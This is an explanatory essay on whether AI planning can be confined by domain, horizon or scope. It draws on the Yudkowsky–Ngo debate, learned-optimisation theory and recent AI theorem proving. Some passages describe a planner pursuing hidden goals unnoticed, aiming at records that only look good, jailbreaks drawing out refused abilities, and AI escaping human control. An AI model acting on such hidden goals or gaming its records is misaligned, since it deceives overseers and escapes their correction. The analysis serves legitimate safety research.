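# Can planning ability in AI be confined to narrow domains, short horizons or limited goals?

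## What is consequentialist planning, and what would confining it mean?

Consequentialist planning means predicting the consequences of possible actions and choosing those most likely to bring about a target outcome. Someone who sets an alarm for five to catch a flight is planning in this sense. So is a chess program that looks many moves ahead and picks the sequence with the best result. "Consequentialist" here describes how a system chooses its actions, whatever the merits of the outcome, and does not refer to the moral theory of the same name.

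Much of an AI system's usefulness comes from its ability to plan, and so does much of its potential danger. A system that can plan how to achieve what its users want may also be able to plan for outcomes they don't want, or achieve what they want by means they wouldn't approve of. One response is to confine the ability by building a system that plans very well about protein design, or over the next hour, or for one small job, but badly otherwise. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this is possible. Some think planning is close to a single general skill, so a system that plans well in one domain will plan well in nearly all of them. Others think it consists of specialised skills that engineers can build separately.

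One example is an AI that schedules a hospital's operating theatres. Each morning it has twelve theatres, sixty patients and a limited number of surgeons, anaesthetists and recovery beds, and it must list who operates on whom, where and when.

### The four parts of a planner

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend), describes the core of the idea: the system does X because it forecasts that X leads to a preferred outcome Y. Forecasts are uncertain, so a bare ranking of outcomes is not enough. The planner needs a number for each outcome, so that it can weigh a likely modest result against an unlikely excellent one. In symbols, it picks

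$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

For each available plan $a$, a consequentialist planner multiplies the score $U(o)$ of every possible outcome $o$ by the probability of that outcome given the plan, then adds up the results. It chooses the plan with the highest total.

The probabilities $P$ come from the *world model*, the system's representation of how its surroundings respond to actions. The theatre scheduler's world model covers how long a hip replacement takes, how often a given surgeon runs late, and how that lateness affects the afternoon's operations.

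The "arg max" stands for *search*, which means generating possible plans and comparing them by their predicted results. Sixty operations can be ordered in about $8 \times 10^{81}$ ways, too many for any computer to try, so a practical search has to generate promising candidates. One way is to work backwards. If a recovery bed must be free at three, the patient in it must leave by two, so that patient's operation has to come early.

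The score $U$ is the *goal*, such as the number of patients treated. The set $A$ holds the *available actions*. A scheduler that can only write entries in a calendar is a rather different system from one that can also message staff and order equipment.

These four functions need not be separate pieces of code. Ngo (2022) points out in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* that the game-playing system AlphaZero uses a hand-written search procedure, but a neural network trained only to output actions can also learn to plan implicitly.

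The division is still useful because a limit on one part can leave the other three untouched. A domain is a class of problems with its own objects, actions and regularities. Arbital's *Cognitive domain* gives the example of a robotic car, whose domain is driving legally and safely in a city. The car contains a route-finder, whose domain is finding efficient paths through a network of points and links. The same routine would work on a telephone network or a warehouse, even though it looks like the narrowest part of the car. It is a small case of *general-purpose search*, a search procedure that accepts many different goals and problems without being rebuilt. The theatre scheduler's search might be like this too, and could also timetable school exams. If so, anything that confines the scheduler has to come from its world model, its goal or its available actions.

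### Planning and habit

Many systems get results without planning. "Put the long operations first" is a *heuristic*, a learned rule of thumb for choosing a good action without working out its consequences. A scheduler with a few hundred such rules might fill the operating theatres every day. Arbital's example is a program that learns the video game Pong but has no model of what happens if it moves the paddle. It repeats whatever won last time, which works as long as the game stays the same.

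Programs like that usually come from *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial-and-error training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Training is typically divided into *episodes*, bounded stretches of interaction after which the environment resets. For the scheduler, an episode might be one simulated day. The reward is distinct from the system's goal, as Ngo points out. A scheduler rewarded for full lists might come to aim at full lists, or at lists that look full in the records. It might also have no aim at all, only habits that were rewarded during training.

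Textbook reinforcement learning uses the word "planning" a little differently. In lecture slides for a university course on the subject, Machado defines it as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. By this definition, a scheduler that did all its forecasting overnight and stored the results as rules would have planned, even if during the day it only followed those heuristics without looking ahead.

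The difference between planning and habit matters for confinement because it affects whether a system can take on new goals. Suppose the new goal is to keep one surgeon's theatre empty without anyone noticing. The scheduler made of habits can't pursue it, because no habit that would help was ever rewarded in training. A scheduler with a decent world model and a general-purpose search can start work on it at once.

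### Domain, horizon and scope

Confinement *by domain* means that the system plans well for only one class of problems. The hospital's scheduler might know theatre calendars and nothing else. It could not fill a gap in the list by talking a ward manager into an early discharge, because its world model contains no ward managers. Domain confinement prevents the kind of chain that Arbital calls cross-domain, in which a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the tournament pays prize money, and the money rents a car to drive to the shop for milk. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) put some weight on this kind of confinement because they think that even superhuman systems, if their expert knowledge is limited to one narrow field, are unlikely to have the general knowledge they would need to escape human control.

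Narrowness comes in degrees, as LessWrong's *Narrow AI* notes, and it may be awkward to engineer. Arbital's *Limited AGI* warns that a general AI would use the same machinery to think about cars and planes, rather than separate hand-made modules that its designers could set to different strengths.

Confinement *by planning horizon* limits how far ahead consequences count. A scheduler with a one-day horizon scores today's results and gives no weight to anything after midnight. It has no reason to spend months winning over the committee that sets next year's budget, but it also has no reason to leave any sterile instruments for tomorrow, so a short horizon doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Planning horizon differs from *task length*, the time a job takes a skilled person, which researchers use to measure what AI agents can complete. Bengio and colleagues conflate the two when they describe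 software tasks that take more hours as tasks that need longer-term planning. A job of many hours may consist of small steps that each produce a result at once, while the right choice in a one-minute decision may depend on what happens ten years later.

*Scope* is how much of the world a system's goal, permitted means and effects cover. "Fit today's list into today's theatres" has a small scope, while "minimise all waiting times" has an enormous one, because waiting times depend on every hospital, every medical school and the health of the whole population. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. Goals that look like tasks can fail this definition. Suppose the scheduler maximises the *probability* that today's list fits. That probability never quite reaches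 one, so the scheduler always has some reason to call in another standby anaesthetist.

Limiting a system's planning in one way, such as its domain, need not limit it in another, such as its time horizon. A scheduler that handles only calendars could still plan them five years ahead, and a system that plans no further than tonight could rearrange every hospital in the country. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) lists the traits that make a system goal-directed, and one of them, "scale", covers both large distances and long stretches of time. For confinement, it is better to treat distance and time separately, because the methods for limiting them differ. The list does separate planning (considering many possible sequences of behaviour) from consequentialism (judging them by their outcomes), and it treats every trait as a matter of degree.

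### Lacking an ability and not using it

Suppose a tester asks the theatre scheduler how the hospital could get a rival clinic's surgeons to resign, and the scheduler produces nothing usable. The output would look much the same whether the scheduler lacked any concept of a clinic, could write an excellent plan but had been trained to refuse such requests, or had been given a badly worded question.

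A scheduler is confined in the sense at issue here only if it cannot form the plan. In a September 2021 conversation between the AI researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky used cars to illustrate the difference between refusal and inability. He held that one can ask for a system that is able to drive both red and blue cars but refuses to drive the blue ones, but that one can't build a system that drives red cars very well and lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones. Someone who accepts this can still expect refusal to work. But refusal depends on what the system aims at and how it responds to requests, so further training, a cleverly worded prompt or a change of goal can undo it while leaving the ability intact.

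The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They borrow the distinction between competence and performance from cognitive science. For example, an expert on Ming vases who misjudges one in a dark room still has the expertise. Many similar cases occur in language models, such as when "jailbreak" prompts draw out answers that the same model refuses to give under ordinary conditions.

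So a record of refusals is poor evidence that an ability is missing. A thousand refusals show that training has shaped how the scheduler responds to such requests, but it could refuse in the same way even if it had a detailed model of the rival clinic. Failures when the system does attempt the task are better evidence, though still weak if the tester did not try hard to draw the ability out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test set-up unless it says how the tester elicited the ability. It cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, in which changing the elicitation method moved scores on certain tasks much more than changing the model version did. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists confusing capability with propensity, or what a system tends to do, among the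 faults of existing propensity tests.

The definition of a capability can also hide the problem. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance, across many questions and many wordings of the prompt, stays above a baseline. That average would miss an ability that appears under one wording in a thousand. Anyone relying on confinement has to worry about that one wording, and Harding and Sharadin allow that the bar for reliability should depend on how harmful the ability is. The same 2026 paper usefully distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model needs more training to get. But "absent" doesn't specify how much training. If an afternoon of training would enable a scheduler to plan a hospital's finances, its confinement stops only people who can't do that training.

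Success also doesn't always show that a system has the ability being tested. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a language model told to answer 57 to every question gives the right answer to 23 + 34 without adding anything. A scheduler that produces a good staffing plan may likewise have copied it from a memo in its training data.

### What each side should expect to see

Psychologists call it *transfer* when training in one domain improves performance in another. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) describe transfer as *near* when the domains are closely related, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, and *far* when they are loosely related, as when studying algebra helps with Chinese. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* cites Barnett and Ceci's view that distance should be judged separately by subject matter, situation and task demands. Going from timetabling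 operating theatres to timetabling an endoscopy suite is near on all three counts. Timetabling airline crews is further away in subject matter but still near in task demands, while talking surgeons out of a strike is far in nearly every way.

Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains* frames the dispute as one about how far apart such domains are. Would an AI with superhuman skill at designing cars, including their software, be a short step from designing aeroplanes? Would it be at least as good as people at inventing mathematical proofs? Would it have to understand human psychology? Someone who thinks a general learning method is the natural way to master any hard domain will tend to say yes to the first two, while someone who thinks specialised designs are more natural will expect a superhuman engineer that is nowhere near being a mathematician.

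Suppose the theatre scheduler's makers train it on theatres until it beats every human planner, and then have it schedule an airline's crews. If its planning skill is specialised, its performance should collapse, and learning the new job should take about as much training as starting from nothing. If the skill is general, performance may still drop at first, because the scheduler doesn't yet know how long pilots may legally fly, but it should recover much faster than a fresh system learns. Since performance could drop in either case, the speed of relearning is a better measure than the initial drop. The same test applies to time horizons. A scheduler trained on single days should quickly learn to plan a month if its skill is general, and struggle if it isn't.

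Near transfer doesn't distinguish the two views very well, since hardly anyone doubts that learning to schedule operating theatres would help with scheduling endoscopy. A large language model that plans competently for both theatres and airlines doesn't distinguish them well either, because such models train on text from almost every domain, and that text may have covered both. A clean test needs a system whose training the experimenter controls, or at least knows in detail.

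## Why might planning skill be general by nature?

On 5 and 8 September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo discussed, among other things, whether an AI could be very good at one hard problem without being nearly as good at many others. Ngo thought AI systems might come to understand the world far better than people do while being much less "agentic", or less equipped to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky doubted it. He was answering Ngo's particular questions, and he asked readers not to treat any of his answers as his main argument. Several of the answers still fit together, roughly as follows.

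1. Many problems that look different share one structure. There is something to choose (a chess move, a proof, a drug), a process that turns the choice into a result, and a way of scoring the result. Solving the problem means finding a choice whose result scores high.
2. A hard problem contains many subproblems with this same structure.
3. A few patterns that work together across all the subproblems are easier to find than a separate trick for each. Training that pushes hard enough will therefore tend to find the shared patterns first.
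4. Patterns that work across so many subproblems depend little on the domain they came from, so they are close to what other domains need.
5. So a system trained to be very good at one hard domain will, by default, have most of the machinery for planning in others.

Yudkowsky insisted on the words "by default". He thought engineers who really understood minds could build one with almost any gap, even a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. But he didn't expect the builders of the first powerful systems to understand minds that well.

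Nate Soares, who moderated, described the third step another way. A plan that achieves something difficult needs many actions that don't undo one another. Someone who trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange for nothing. Soares compared a plan without such waste to a laser, in which all the light waves travel in step. On this view, training that removes the waste builds a general ability to keep actions on target, which works equally well for any target.

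### Red cars, blue cars and the missing cortex

Yudkowsky's red and blue cars, from the previous section, illustrate the fourth step. Steering, braking and judging gaps in traffic don't depend on the paint, so a system that learns them in red cars has learned them for blue ones too. He agreed that someone could in principle build a driver that is helpless in a blue car. But the first good driver of red cars that *gradient descent* finds will drive blue ones as well. (Gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks: it adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps, each of which improves its score.)

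The example of red and blue cars is persuasive because everyone already knows that paint makes no difference to driving. Nobody knows whether scheduling operating theatres and talking surgeons out of a strike, for example, need the same planning skill or very different ones.

Yudkowsky's evidence that seemingly distant skills are closely related came mostly from humans. The brain has a visual cortex for seeing and a cerebellum that helps control movement, but people can design cars without what he called a "Car Design Cortex". Evolution selected our ancestors for skills like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains also enabled people to build nuclear power plants, which had played no part in our ancestors' survival.

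Yudkowsky also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In a 2008 debate with him, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3 generalised more widely than Yudkowsky himself had predicted in that debate, and with a simpler design. This is good evidence that one architecture can learn many domains, but weaker evidence that learning one domain gives a model skill in the others, since GPT-3's training text covered nearly all of them.

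### Ngo's replies

Ngo thought the human case was misleading. A genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so every person has to learn about the world from scratch. Evolution therefore favoured brains that could learn almost anything. A neural network doesn't have this bottleneck because it keeps what it learned in training. Our ancestors also had to spend their days surviving, whereas an AI can spend its whole training on maths. Yudkowsky accepted both points.

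Ngo concluded from this that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He argued that evolution did very little to make human brains good at science and a great deal to make them good at gaining power over others. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but warned that anyone who doesn't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how good an AI can get at science without the other ability. Ngo answered that ignorance also biases people the other way, because they lump together abilities whose mechanisms they don't understand. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be much more likely to assume that any mind that sees must also hear. Both biases are plausible, so neither shows how much the two abilities have in common.

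Ngo's best example was an AI trained only to prove theorems, perhaps by having one system set problems for another. He thought it could become far better than any human without acquiring any goals about the world outside mathematics. Yudkowsky first replied that human mathematicians reuse the reasoning they apply to handaxes and other people, and that they pursue many goals in their work, such as proving a small result on the way to a large one. But he then conceded that a program might memorise a huge number of fairly shallow proof patterns, search deeply among them, and so prove something like the ABC conjecture (a famous problem about whole numbers) without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. An outer search program like AlphaZero's could supply the direction. He thought a superhuman prover of formal theorems that wasn't agentic would plausibly be much easier to build than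 other systems of comparable power, and that skill at theorem proving would spread to dangerous domains more slowly than most skills. He said he would switch to working on that if one machine-checked proof could save the world.

Ngo had in mind a system that understood mathematics *more* deeply than people do and perhaps understood nothing else, but Yudkowsky had conceded only a shallow one with a vast memory. Yudkowsky also thought that the useful work lay elsewhere. A scientist has to model the real world to invent hypotheses about it, and designing experiments that tell those hypotheses apart requires planning.

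Much of the rest of the debate was about the difference between shallow and deep patterns. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had mostly memorised shallow ones. Ngo counted GPT-3 as some evidence for his own view, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky proposed testing a system on an example slightly outside its training data. If it failed, he argued, it had never learned a deep method. He admitted that the results of such tests could be counterintuitive. He would have liked to say that a model might learn to compute 27 × 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, but OpenAI's programming model Codex had shown that the two abilities are very closely related.

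Ngo argued that the ability to reason about causing effects in the world comes in degrees, so an AI could have a little of it, depending on its training. For instance, it might reason well over a few days but not over a month. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than what is needed to produce any at all. He compared it to making mRNA vaccines in the sixteenth century, where someone who could make one would not find a million much harder. The comparison fits planning less well than factory production. Nearly all the difficulty of factory production lies in the first unit, whereas looking thirty moves ahead in chess is much harder than looking three ahead.

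Ngo also asked why an AI that designs molecular machines would learn to model people if it would earn far more reward in training by getting better at design than by starting to model people. Yudkowsky answered that reward was not why humans developed nuclear power either. This is a fair reply, but it again relies on the human case, and Ngo had already given reasons to think that humans are unusual.

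A disagreement about method underlay all this. Ngo complained that Yudkowsky put too much trust in one very abstract idea, and later asked what it had correctly predicted in advance. Without such predictions, he couldn't distinguish it from an evocative theory like George Soros's "reflexivity". Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard because his idea was more like probability theory, which nobody expects to predict a new planet, than like Newton's theory of gravity. He said the proper question is how we know that a real system ends up close to the abstraction. That defends the first step of his argument, which is close to a definition, but not the third, because what gradient descent finds first is an empirical question. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the debate, expected learned heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to planning, and took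 Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change.

### How one search can serve many goals

Yudkowsky said little about how a search might work in many domains. John Wentworth gave a more detailed account in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). His definition of general-purpose search requires only that the search can plan for a fairly broad range of problems or goals.

Wentworth points out that people search for a plan by thinking mostly about *constraints*, starting with the tightest, and each one rules out a great many plans at once. Someone who needs groceries and has a dozen shops to choose from but a nearly full calendar looks for a free hour first. They then pick a shop near wherever they will be, remember the frozen food, and move the trip to the end of the day. Inventing whole plans at random and throwing out the bad ones would be hopelessly slow.

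*Subproblems* are another major reason planning skill might be general. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle also looks for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento. Each of these is itself a route-finding problem with different endpoints, so the program can solve it by calling the same procedure again. It is therefore useful for a search procedure to accept many goals, even if its makers care about only one. The theatre scheduler from the previous section may exist only to get as many patients treated as possible, but to do that it must solve problems like "free a recovery bed by three". If it has one procedure that takes any such target, someone could also give it the target "keep this surgeon's theatre empty".

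Efficient search also needs heuristics, and those are usually specialised. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with finding roads but is useless for moderating an online debate. Wentworth answers that general methods exist for producing heuristics. The best understood is to relax the problem by dropping most of its constraints, then use the solution to the easier version as a guide to the full problem. If you ignore the walls in a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so it makes sense to explore first in directions that shorten the straight-line distance to the exit. The scheduler could ignore everything except recovery beds, see which lists the beds allow, and then add back the surgeons and anaesthetists.

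Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a person with little free time benefits from settling on a time first, whether they are planning a holiday or a trip to the dentist. This suggests that limiting a planner to one goal within a domain will be difficult, because nearly everything it has learned there also serves other goals. But it also suggests that moving a planner to a new domain takes extra work, since the old heuristics may not apply and the system must then generate or learn new ones.

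In the comments, Oliver Sourbut pointed out that the definition is too broad, since it includes inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, which works for any data but for no other kind of problem. The definition therefore depends heavily on what counts as a "fairly broad range". Leon Lang noted that "relax the problem" is an incomplete instruction, because it requires a planner that can already tell which constraints it can sensibly drop. A system might therefore be able to relax problems in hospitals but not in courtrooms.

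### When training produces search

A useful procedure threatens confinement only if training finds it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered when to expect this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a trained network a *mesa-optimiser* if it searches internally for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. Noughts and crosses doesn't require such a search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. They expected games like chess and Go to require one, because these games branch into too many positions for any set of fixed rules to cover.

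A small mathematical model makes the point about variety. Suppose a system must cope with $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a completely different response. Training has a total budget of $P$ bits of "optimisation power", where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. It can spend the budget on tuning a response to each situation in advance, or on building a search that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation comes up. Building that search costs $f(x)$ bits, and the remainder is divided among the $N$ situations. The best choice is

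$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right)$$

subject to $f(x)$ not exceeding $P$.

For example, suppose $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With two kinds of situation, the best $x$ is 1 and each situation gets 49.5 bits of advance tuning, so the system relies almost entirely on habit. With ten kinds, the best $x$ is 5 and each gets only 7.5 bits of tuning. With twenty or more, the best $x$ is 10 and the whole budget goes to search.

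Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. One that bears directly on confinement is that the cost $f(x)$ doesn't depend on $N$. They justify this by saying that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same in every environment. The model therefore assumes that search is general and can't be used as evidence for it. The assumption is reasonable for a scheduler facing thousands of different patient lists, but much less obvious for a system that must handle patient lists, court cases and submarines.

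Besides variety, a preference for simplicity can also push training towards search. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be a compact substitute for a long list of instructions. For example, a list of every turn through one enormous maze is long, while a procedure for solving mazes is short. If the pressure for simplicity is strong enough, a network trained only on that maze may learn to solve *all* mazes. Narrow training data therefore may not guarantee a narrow skill, although the skill in this example would still be limited to mazes.

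People disagree about how strong that pressure is. Wentworth relies on it as well, and Ivan Vendrov objected in the comments that ordinary training favours networks whose internal numbers are small, which is different from favouring networks with short descriptions. He said that if training produced compact solutions, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred, but they had managed only a factor of about two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two was already substantial, and that he had some mathematics hinting that the two kinds of simplicity are related. Despite his objection, Vendrov became more inclined to expect learned search, because he found the case for general heuristic-generators convincing.

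Hubinger and colleagues list several other conditions, of which these bear most on confinement:

| Makes learned search more likely | Makes it less likely |
|---|---|
| Large networks that can express many algorithms | Tables that store a separate answer for every input |
| Memory for intermediate results | Penalties on computing time, which favour rules worked out in advance |
| Tasks that involve predicting people, who plan themselves | Narrow tasks with little variety |
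| A path of small improvements that leads to a working search | A search that is useless until most of it is in place |

Today's leading AI models fall mostly in the left-hand column. They are very large, they learn from text written by people, and they can write out long chains of reasoning and read them back, which serves as memory. A small network trained on one hospital's calendar, with a strict limit on computing time, would fall mostly in the right-hand column.

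### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* seem to rule out general problem-solving. According to them, every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, and so no better than guessing. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a version for search in 1997.

If every possible operating-theatre schedule had a random score written on its back, you could learn nothing about one schedule's score from seeing another's, even if the two differed by a single swap of patients. A clever search would therefore do no better than turning over schedules blindly.

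In real schedules, though, swapping two patients usually changes the result only a little. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite the theorem as proof that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that researchers should concentrate on specific domains. This argument is flawed because it assumes that all problems are equally likely, which implies that past examples carry no information about new ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption absurd for any real situation.

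A string of zeros and ones has structure if a short program can produce it, and the length of the shortest such program is the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than the string. An average over all possible strings is therefore an average over almost pure noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks already favour that kind of structure.

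Some no-free-lunch results don't rely on averages. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) collects several for systems that learn patterns in streams of zeros and ones. The basic idea is that any method of predicting the next digit fails on the stream in which every digit is the opposite of what the method predicts. So no learner succeeds everywhere, but this doesn't imply that a learner that succeeds in hospitals must fail in airlines.

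The theorems imply that a planning skill can carry over from one domain to another only if the two share some structure that the skill can exploit. The fourth step of Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on a fact about the world as well as facts about search. The theorems can't establish whether hospitals, markets and human conversations share enough structure, but experiments on transfer between domains can provide evidence.

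### Specialised humans and specialised machines

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) challenges the best evidence for general intelligence, human beings. The paper, co-written by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues that people seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Ordinary software easily beats Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, and people can't navigate by echo as bats do. On this account, evolution gave humans a set of skills for surviving in the physical world and an impressive ability to adapt within a limited range.

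Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people's time and memory are limited, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

That may be true, but the sliver of skills that people can learn includes all the skills that confinement is supposed to prevent. A hospital worries about its scheduling AI learning finance, persuasion and computer security, which are all skills people can learn. People can also learn car design and nuclear engineering, and Yudkowsky's argument requires no more generality than that.

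The paper's case for specialised AI is that resources are limited. A system that uses all its capacity for one task should do better at it than a system that divides the same capacity among many. Training on several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes the system worse at another. To limit this, some large models send different inputs to different specialised parts of the network. The paper's main example of success is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It argues that the AI used for protein folding shouldn't also be the one that does household chores.

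All this gives engineers a reason to want specialists, and perhaps customers a reason to buy them, but it doesn't show that a specialist in a task that requires planning would be unable to plan for other tasks. AlphaFold is also a less telling example than it seems, because it predicts a structure and doesn't have to choose actions to produce one. Yudkowsky raised this point with Ngo in 2021. He said people could perhaps safely design molecular machines with a successor to AlphaFold if the task posed only the kind of challenge that protein folding does, but he didn't believe it did.

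Goldfeder and colleagues note that even simple formal planning problems become intractable in the worst case, so a planner restricted to certain environments, goals and actions can avoid difficulties that a fully general one can't. This is probably the paper's best argument for confinement. Elsewhere they recommend world models because these allow planning and the transfer of skill to new tasks without further training. They also propose building a system that could adapt until it exceeded humans at *any* task humans can do, and they would measure its success by how fast it adapts. A theatre scheduler built to that specification might start out knowing only theatres and become an expert in hospital finance within days. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general", but the adaptability they want would still make a planner hard to confine.

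### Theorem proving as a test

Ngo's superhuman theorem prover was hypothetical in 2021, and the first systems to come close resembled the design that Yudkowsky had conceded. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language.

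The largest results of 2026 also came from the leading companies' main models. In October OpenAI released several hundred results on open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an "internal frontier model" ("frontier" is the industry's term for a company's most capable systems). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems, 63% of them full solutions, using an average of around three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

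On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers questions about gardening. But Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, so some of the high-level planning was human.

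This history supports Yudkowsky's view of what developers would build. Nobody had to choose between a superhuman mathematician that knew only mathematics and one that had broad knowledge as well, because ordinary commercial development produced the second kind. An engineer who wants a prover confined to mathematics now has to build one deliberately and compete with general models that are already excellent.

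It is much weaker evidence on whether planning skill is general by nature. Claude and OpenAI's model learned from text on nearly every subject, so their skill outside mathematics may not have come from learning mathematics. AlphaProof isn't a clear test either, because it started from a language model.

The proofs also don't settle the dispute over shallow and deep patterns. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts who worked through the proof found no new concepts, only unexpected connections between old ones. The mathematician Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Such a synthesis might come from a very large memory combined with a long search, as Yudkowsky had allowed, or from a deep understanding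 of number theory.

Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a serious warning. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his comment that the methods behind the proof should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. This claim is about a training method, and it could be true even if each trained system stayed within its own domain. A company might use one method to train separate systems that are superb at proving theorems, designing chips and scheduling theatres, none of which could do the others' jobs. To apply the relearning test from the previous section, someone would have to train a prover on formal mathematics alone, with no human text, and then give it theatres to schedule.

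## Does the search method or the world model limit what a planner can reach?

A search procedure can be completely general while the planner that uses it is narrow. An early example is the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created in 1957 and intended as a universal problem-solving machine. It was the first program to separate knowledge of a problem from the method for solving it.

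GPS used *means-ends analysis*. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked up an action that tends to reduce differences of that kind. If the action couldn't be used yet, making it usable became a subgoal. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces part of a run on a logic problem. Near the end, the current expression is "(P or Q) and R" and the goal is "(Q or P) and R". GPS finds that the left-hand parts differ, applies a rule that swaps the two halves of an "or", and gets an exact match. Earlier in the run, GPS drops one subgoal because it is no easier than another already set.

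In 1969 George Ernst and Newell described GPS working on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, parsing sentences, and ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. But UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* notes that the program needed domain-specific knowledge for each new area. Someone had to supply the possible states, the actions that change them, and a table connecting each kind of difference between the current state and the goal to the actions that might reduce it.

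The General Problem Solver never solved real-world problems. Newell called methods like means-ends analysis "weak" because they need little information about a domain and so get little guidance from it. If ten actions are possible at each step, there are ten billion ten-step plans. Domain knowledge that rules out half the actions at every step makes the search about a thousand times shorter. The programs that proved useful in the 1970s had a lot of such knowledge. Stanford's DENDRAL, for example, used detailed rules from chemists to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

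### One search, two domains

A* (pronounced "A star") is a search algorithm from 1968 that route-finders still use. It gives every place $n$ on a map a score:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

At each step, A* examines the place $n$ with the lowest $g(n) + h(n)$, where $g(n)$ is the time needed to reach $n$ by the best route found so far and $h(n)$ estimates the time remaining. If $h$ never overestimates, the route A* returns is the quickest.

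Suppose a van has to take blood from a depot to a hospital. Three roads leave the depot, and travel times are estimated as if the van could drive in a straight line at top speed.

| First stop | Minutes so far, $g$ | Estimate to hospital, $h$ | Total, $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Bridge | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Park | 3 | 12 | 15 |

A* tries the market first. The winding road from there to the hospital takes 9 minutes, for a total of 13. The bridge has a score of 10, so A* checks it before accepting this route. The hospital is 6 minutes from the bridge, for a total of 11. No remaining option scores below 11, so A* returns the route over the bridge. It never explores routes beyond the park, although the park is the closest place to the depot.

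The code needs a starting state, a test for the goal, a list of actions with their results and costs, and an estimate. None of these has to involve roads. Take the theatre scheduler at one o'clock, with every recovery bed full. It needs a free bed, the costs are minutes of staff time, and its world model contains four facts:

- A ward manager can empty a ward bed by approving an early discharge (15 minutes).
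- If a ward bed is empty, a porter can move a recovering patient into it (10 minutes).
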